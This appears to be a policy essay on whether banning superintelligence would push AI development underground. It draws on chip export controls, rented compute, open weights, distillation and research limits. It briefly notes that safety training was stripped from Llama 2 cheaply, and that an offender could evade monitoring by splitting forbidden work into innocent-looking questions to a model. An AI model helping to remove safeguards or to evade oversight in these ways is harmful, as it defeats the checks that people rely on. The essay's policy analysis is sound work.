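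Miners also sell to a worldwide market and do not need customers at home. AI companies earn most of their money from businesses and consumers in rich countries. If those countries also banned the sale of superintelligence, a company that moved to build one would have to give up its lawful revenue while it did so. China's miners did not face this choice because the ban had already ended their lawful business.

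Bitcoin machines were also easy to replace, because Chinese firms made most of them and no government tried to stop those firms from selling abroad. By contrast, a few firms in countries that cooperate closely with the United States supply most AI chips and the equipment for making them.

On the other hand, AI developers can take their most valuable assets with them very easily. A model with 671 billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes about an hour and a half to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection:

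$$\frac{671 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{10^{9}} \approx 5{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

American law could make such a transfer a crime. Exporters of controlled technology already need a licence, and the "deemed export" rule extends this requirement to anyone who shares the technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest using the same rule to contain AI research.

Controls on software have a poor record. Until the late 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and American companies and programmers responded by moving the work abroad. RSA Security, for example, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to sell encryption products that it could not freely export from the United States. Writing encryption software took only a few skilled people and ordinary computers. Research on AI algorithms would probably move as easily, but training a frontier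 model takes a very large number of chips.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

Chinese AI companies have already moved some of their training abroad while remaining based in China. The United States bars the sale of its best AI chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sold in third countries for entities headquartered in China. It was unclear whether the rule covered renting time on a chip. Demand then rose in China's neighbours, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, though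 a billing address does not show where a chip ended up.

Renting was mostly lawful, unlike smuggling, and is probably the best evidence on how AI work responds when one government's rules differ from its neighbours'. The companies' staff and owners stayed in China, and only the computing moved abroad. American officials have accused Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres in this way.

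In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate rented access to chips as it does exports, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. In June two congressmen proposed a milder bill that would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Chinese companies expected tighter rules, and in November a large cloud provider and several smaller laboratories were looking into reserving Nvidia capacity abroad while they still could, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*.

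The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule without waiting for the Senate, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, and that a data centre also needs permission if it later begins serving such a customer. Operators already serving these customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions themselves.

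The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or 51 days, to reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling. They would need 84 years for one of the largest runs of 2025. So if operators obey it, the rule will prevent frontier training on rented chips but still leave room for runs that the treaty would forbid. A Chinese company could also rent 750 chips from each of several unrelated operators. If it joined them into one training run, the data centres would probably count as linked, but each operator might not know about the others.

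The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act. That support suggested the bureau needed new powers from Congress, but it now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

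Suppliers and host countries have begun to adjust anyway. Nvidia has told buyers it will not sell to anyone who rents out more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Yet more than three years passed between the 2023 rule and this one, long enough to train several generations of models.

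Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. An American laboratory that wanted to leave could therefore send its chips to Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could buy them. The exemption makes sense for a policy aimed at China, but Congress would have to close it if it banned superintelligence at home.

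### Countries that stay out of an agreement

Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail without wider enforcement, because companies in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed treaty would therefore give members security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and let them keep using their own chips under supervision. Countries that do not join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and then sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the work. The treaty would encourage but not require members to gather intelligence on outsiders.

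The draft also covers work that companies split between countries. No member could fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research, or supply tools or chips for it. If a company in one country hired someone in another to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments that had signed would have a duty to stop the part in its country. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to work this way, keeping staff at home and renting chips abroad. The clause would stop them unless all the parts were in countries outside the treaty.

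Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well these measures would work. The measures would probably work best against a small country that imports its chips and depends on trade with members, and worst against a nuclear-armed power. ControlAI proposes similar penalties for a longer list of offences, including building data centres above a certain size and automating too much of the economy. Governments would find it very hard to agree on a limit for automation.

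ControlAI opposes a US-only ban on building data centres, partly because companies could build abroad. It also calls the idea "unilateral disarmament," since the United States would give up computing power that is also useful for science and defence while China kept building. But ControlAI supports national bans on superintelligence itself, because it thinks an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. On that view, a country loses nothing by refusing to build one, even if other countries do.

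For chips and data centres, ControlAI wants agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first. But one reluctant country can then delay the agreement for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some still have not, although nearly every country has stopped testing.

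### How suppliers limit where enrichment happens

Nobody is known to have moved an enrichment business abroad to escape the law, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment and a company could in principle look for a country willing to host it. Governments own or license the plants, and the firms that supply the technology will not sell it freely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell listed nuclear equipment only to countries that accept inspections. Some suppliers demand more than inspections. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates gave up any right to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation.

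This is a good model for Scher and colleagues' proposal, since countries would get chips in exchange for inspections. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects that controls could start with the few companies that supply the hardware, before any international agreement.

Supplier countries' controls on enrichment equipment failed when production moved to a country with weaker laws. Khan's network had a Malaysian engineering company make thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and sent them through Dubai. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every country to control the trade in materials and equipment for weapons of mass destruction, but Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

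No workshop in a third country can currently make advanced AI chips the way one in Malaysia made centrifuge parts. But an AI developer can use chips on another continent and download the result, whereas a country that wants enriched uranium has to take delivery of it. Chip suppliers therefore have to monitor their customers' customers, as the new American rule tries to do, which centrifuge suppliers never had to do.

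### Which countries a ban would need

A ban in a country that does not supply chips would mostly move the work abroad. If Britain passed Sobel's bill and no other country followed, Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could transfer the prohibited research to its parent company's offices in California. The bill might still persuade other governments to act, but it would not slow development much by itself.

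An American ban would have a bigger effect, because the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Companies could not rebuild that capacity abroad in a few months, as the Bitcoin miners did. But if Washington left its chip export rules unchanged, they could order new chips for the Gulf or South-East Asia, and within a few years the result might look much like Bitcoin mining after 2021.

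The United States could prevent most of that by refusing licences, since its export rules already cover data centres abroad. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea enforced the same policy, almost nobody could sell a company that left enough new chips for frontier development. The company might still rent or buy existing chips. Megaspeed's data centres alone held tens of thousands, so the supplying countries would also need to know where earlier exports had gone.

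China could continue without the other supplying countries. It makes some chips of its own, and by ChinaTalk's count it already has enough chips for eleven of the largest training runs of 2025 at the same time. Refusing to sell China more chips would slow its companies, and probably already has. A ban by the other supplying countries could keep development out of most of the world, but it would leave China as the permissive jurisdiction, and companies there already say they want to build superintelligence.

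## Where both analogies fail

Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also release the weights of many of their models, so if every government banned training tomorrow, people in most countries would still have recent models on their own computers. Bootleggers and uranium smugglers had no comparable stock. AI also differs from whisky and uranium in that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, AI systems can help build their successors, and a single successful violation might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

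### Copies that outlast a ban

Whisky gets used up, and a country that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium, but a model's weights can be copied in minutes or hours for almost nothing. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft because material is missing from their accounts, whereas nothing goes missing when somebody copies weights.

American officials have tried to control weights much as they control chips. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. A later official letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, anywhere. Such measures apply to weights that a company still guards, so they cannot control V4, DeepSeek's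 main 2026 model, which the company published under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it.

Published models are only months behind the best ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found a longer gap of about eight months, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months, but ChinaTalk's reviewers wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap felt longer.

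The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. CAISI found V4 roughly level with the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but behind them on tests CAISI had committed to in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it scored 47 on a broad index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same article suggests that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind now that American rules make chips harder to rent. A gap of three to nine months is probably a fair estimate.

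A small group can do a good deal with such a model. If it has a trillion weights, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025 did, and stores each in four bits, it takes up

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 5 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes, or 500 gigabytes}$$

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so one machine can run it. At Scher and colleagues' prices, eight of the chips cost about $250,000. Their proposed treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

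The group could also change the model. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere taught a published model with 32 billion weights to reason at length, using 1,000 problems for which a Google model had written out the reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, at most

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 1{,}560 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or a four-hundredth of the amount at which the treaty would begin to require approval. Other researchers had already shown, in 2023, that they could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Businesses do the same sort of work for ordinary reasons. The accounting firm EY and the payments company Ramp are adjusting Nvidia's published models to handle financial documents, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports. Changing every weight of a very large model takes a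 much bigger machine, though no longer an American one, since *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes doing so to the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei chips.

A company that guards its model's weights can still lose some of what they contain through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers the guarded model gives to customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount of text needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a developer uses to train a model from scratch. Distillation copies narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge, especially when the copy is small. R1 itself scored 97.3 per cent on competition mathematics problems and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 14 billion weights scored 93.9 and 59.1 per cent. One with 1.5 billion weights, small enough for a phone, scored 83.9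 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science, where guessing would earn about 25.

The argument that a ban would drive AI underground is very strong for existing models but rather weak for better ones. People could keep sharing forbidden weights, but copying a model doesn't make it more capable. The date of a ban therefore matters more than it did for alcohol. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, they would have to police AI use as well as training, which would be far more intrusive.

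### Better algorithms and scarce chips

Better distilling wastes less grain and better centrifuges use less electricity, but a bomb still requires kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI development has no fixed minimum of this kind. Improvements in algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need, and they spread as knowledge, which customs officers cannot seize.

According to the AI version of the iron law of prohibition, restricting chips speeds up such improvements. The closest thing to a test is the American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, and the usual example is DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation." A researcher who had worked in both countries told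 the Internet Governance Project, for *DeepSeek OCR* (2025), that Chinese laboratories had reorganised their work around getting the most from each chip, while American ones concentrated on scale. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

Chinese laboratories also publish their methods. Trivium China (2026) describes DeepSeek's research as a playbook for other Chinese companies short of chips. The forum commenter Archimedes, in *Archimedes's Shortform*, thinks the effect may be global, because American companies can adopt the same methods and apply them with many more chips. If so, export controls have pushed Chinese researchers to develop efficiency methods that companies everywhere can use.

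There are good reasons to doubt that the controls caused DeepSeek's success, however. Lin and Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), point out that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years, a total saving of

$$2^{144/8} \approx 262{,}000 \text{ times}$$

and that DeepSeek's gains fit this trend. They add that the company had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips from before the controls and trained its model on the H800, an export version that matched the H100's performance. DeepSeek was therefore not very short of chips when it made its best-known advance. It also had another source of efficient habits. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who gave evidence to Congress, traced some of them to its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, since such firms have long competed on how much they can get out of their computers.

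DeepSeek's low training cost was less surprising than the headlines implied. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to DeepSeek's design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours of training, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This comparison checks only the cost, not whether DeepSeek got an unusually good model for the money.

Where chips really were scarce, the shortage seems to have hurt developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the next model was the best open one on tests of knowledge but still trailed the proprietary leaders on some of them. The Council on Foreign Relations'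 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* partly credits chip controls for a seven-month American lead and says DeepSeek lacked the computing power to serve large numbers of customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the controls did not prevent competitive models but may have made it harder to offer them at scale.

Epoch AI explains why a chip shortage would also slow research on algorithms. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, because an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one. A company with a tenth of the chips can test far fewer ideas. The modern language model, the laws relating a model's performance to its size, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Scarcity does encourage some gambles that a richer company would avoid,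 because a failed full-scale experiment costs the richer company much more.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But these companies make chips or the equipment for them, and they may have spent more only because they had to invent substitutes for things they used to buy.

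The chip shortage appears to have changed what Chinese researchers worked on more than it sped up progress overall. This roughly fits the economics of smuggling, in which the cost of evasion makes whisky cheaper relative to beer and so changes what people drink without making them drink more. Nobody can observe how Chinese research would have gone with all the chips it wanted, so the shortage could still have sped up progress modestly.

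The draft treaty's limits on research do not depend on any such acceleration, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies them by ordinary progress in algorithms and hardware. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. The computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Occasional jumps come with little warning, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the requirement 7.2-fold on its own. And some other way of building AI might need so few chips that tracking them would be pointless. At threefold a year, a result that took 230,000 H100s in 2025 would need only the 16 that the treaty leaves unmonitored after

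$$\log_3 \frac{230{,}000}{16} \approx 8.7 \text{ years}$$

and sooner if chips also kept getting cheaper.

Under the draft treaty, an international body would sort sensitive research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. The prohibited work, which would also be illegal to publish, could include better general training methods, ways of training outside monitored sites and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. *Article VIII* of the version that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book would also cover any improvement in how efficiently frontier models run.

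Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea." Lawful users would miss out on cheaper AI that uses less power. Critics of a pause add that the restrictions would slow safety work, because researchers learn to control AI systems by experimenting on strong ones and often improve the systems' abilities in the process. The restrictions also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anybody thought of it, and no court has settled whether that violates free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

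AI research would also be harder to monitor than bomb design. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people. That would leave 70 of the conference-goers, and only eight people wrote the transformer paper. But those eight had Google's computers and colleagues, and 70 offenders in different countries would have to find one another without attracting the police. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large illegal effort but concede that they might miss a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers. A research ban would probably slow the spread of ideas a great deal but not stop it.

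### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building AI, so a hidden project might gain from the models it holds. Whisky and enriched uranium can't help anyone design better stills or centrifuges.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and benefits from impressive ones. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported more mixed results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent test in which AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In April, Epoch AI judged the gains from such help perhaps noticeable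 but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

The gain stays small as long as people must do most of the work. If AI does a share $s$ of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s}$$

Automating 26 per cent of the work would speed it up by a factor of about 1.35, which is generous because the AI's work takes time and people have to check it. At 90 per cent the factor would be 10, so later gains in automation matter far more than early ones.

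A private group would get less help from AI than a leading company would. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and open-weight models trail by about six months. A group that relied on published models in August would therefore have had roughly as much help as the leading models gave in February. It would also have to run its AI assistants on the same few chips that it needed for experiments. A government that took over its companies' newest models would avoid the delay, and it would also avoid the chip shortage if it hid enough hardware.

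How much this difference threatens a ban depends mainly on when the ban starts. If the best models at that point could do only part of the research, a hidden project would still need many skilled people, who might talk. If the models could do nearly all of it, a few people with enough chips could continue on their own. Scher and colleagues focused their draft treaty on training because they judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. Going by Anthropic's figures, this judgement seems to be going out of date.

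Monitoring would then become much harder. One proposal is to connect chips with slow cables, so that people can run a finished model but not train a large one. But they would do little to stop a finished model from designing better algorithms. To catch this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the model, and a careful offender could split a forbidden project into many innocent-looking questions.

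### How much leakage a ban can bear

Most of the harm from alcohol grows with the amount people drink, so a liquor ban can partly succeed by reducing drinking. Nuclear controls can also succeed without being perfect. Nine countries have the bomb, yet many people count nonproliferation as a success because the number is not thirty and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as the strongest supporters of an AI ban believe, the ban would have to meet a stricter standard than either.

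Suppose that ten lawful projects each have an even chance of building superintelligence within ten years, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

A ban that stopped nine of ten developers and left the tenth as capable as before would end 90 per cent of the activity but only halve the risk, to 50 per cent.

Supporters of a ban reply that the tenth project would be less capable than before. If hiding cut its chance of success from 50 per cent to 10, the total risk would also fall to 10 per cent. The experience of companies with few chips supports this argument. Epoch AI doubts that a company can fully make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power, and finds that distilling the leaders' models helps such companies most. They also copy the leaders' methods. Under a worldwide ban, a hidden project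 would have no leader to copy, so it would have to run all the failed experiments itself, probably with far less than a tenth of the chips.

Delay has value even if the ban eventually fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of somebody building superintelligence is 20 per cent each year. The chance of getting through a decade without it would be about 11 per cent. If a leaky ban cut the yearly chance to 2 per cent, that would rise to 82 per cent. Scher and colleagues want the time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The time helps only if people use it, and a ban that also hampered safety research would waste some of it. Leaders might also lose confidence in the ban before it failed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders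 would then have to decide which was more dangerous, a rival's secret project or abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Whether hidden developers would take less care

Many critics expect the developers who continue under a ban to be the careless ones, partly because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If twenty governments each make an honest but imperfect estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is, the one that breaks the treaty will probably be one that underestimated the danger. Secrecy also keeps others from learning about accidents, as it did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

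But lawful developers have reasons to hurry too. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a race that none can safely leave, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined it because he thought it would go ahead without him. A hidden project with no rival in sight might take its time. Secret work can also be careful. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But that project could recruit many of the world's best physicists, which an illegal laboratory could not do. Nobody has ever found a hidden frontier AI project, so any estimate of how careless one would be is a guess.

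A hidden project's carelessness matters most to people who think the danger is moderate. If a careful company would certainly build superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a ban would leave a 20 per cent chance of a hidden project succeeding, the hidden project would have to be more than five times as dangerous for the ban to do harm. If the company's chance of catastrophe were 95 per cent, no hidden project could be five times as dangerous.

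People who doubt that superintelligence would be catastrophic judge the same leakage differently. For them, AI's harms are things like fraud and lost jobs, which grow with use as the harms of drink do, so a leaky ban could still prevent a good part of them. Scher and colleagues hope to win some of these people over, since a halt would also reduce unemployment and misuse. But doubters also count what a ban gives up, such as new medicines, and what a government could gain by breaking it. People who expect catastrophe think those who secretly built superintelligence would die with everyone else, but if it is controllable, their government would gain weapons and wealth that law-abiding countries had denied themselves.

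In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept a risk of that size. Most of the researchers thought the risk was lower, and for someone who thinks it is one in a thousand, the benefits lost under a ban and the advantage it gives to cheats may easily outweigh the risk.
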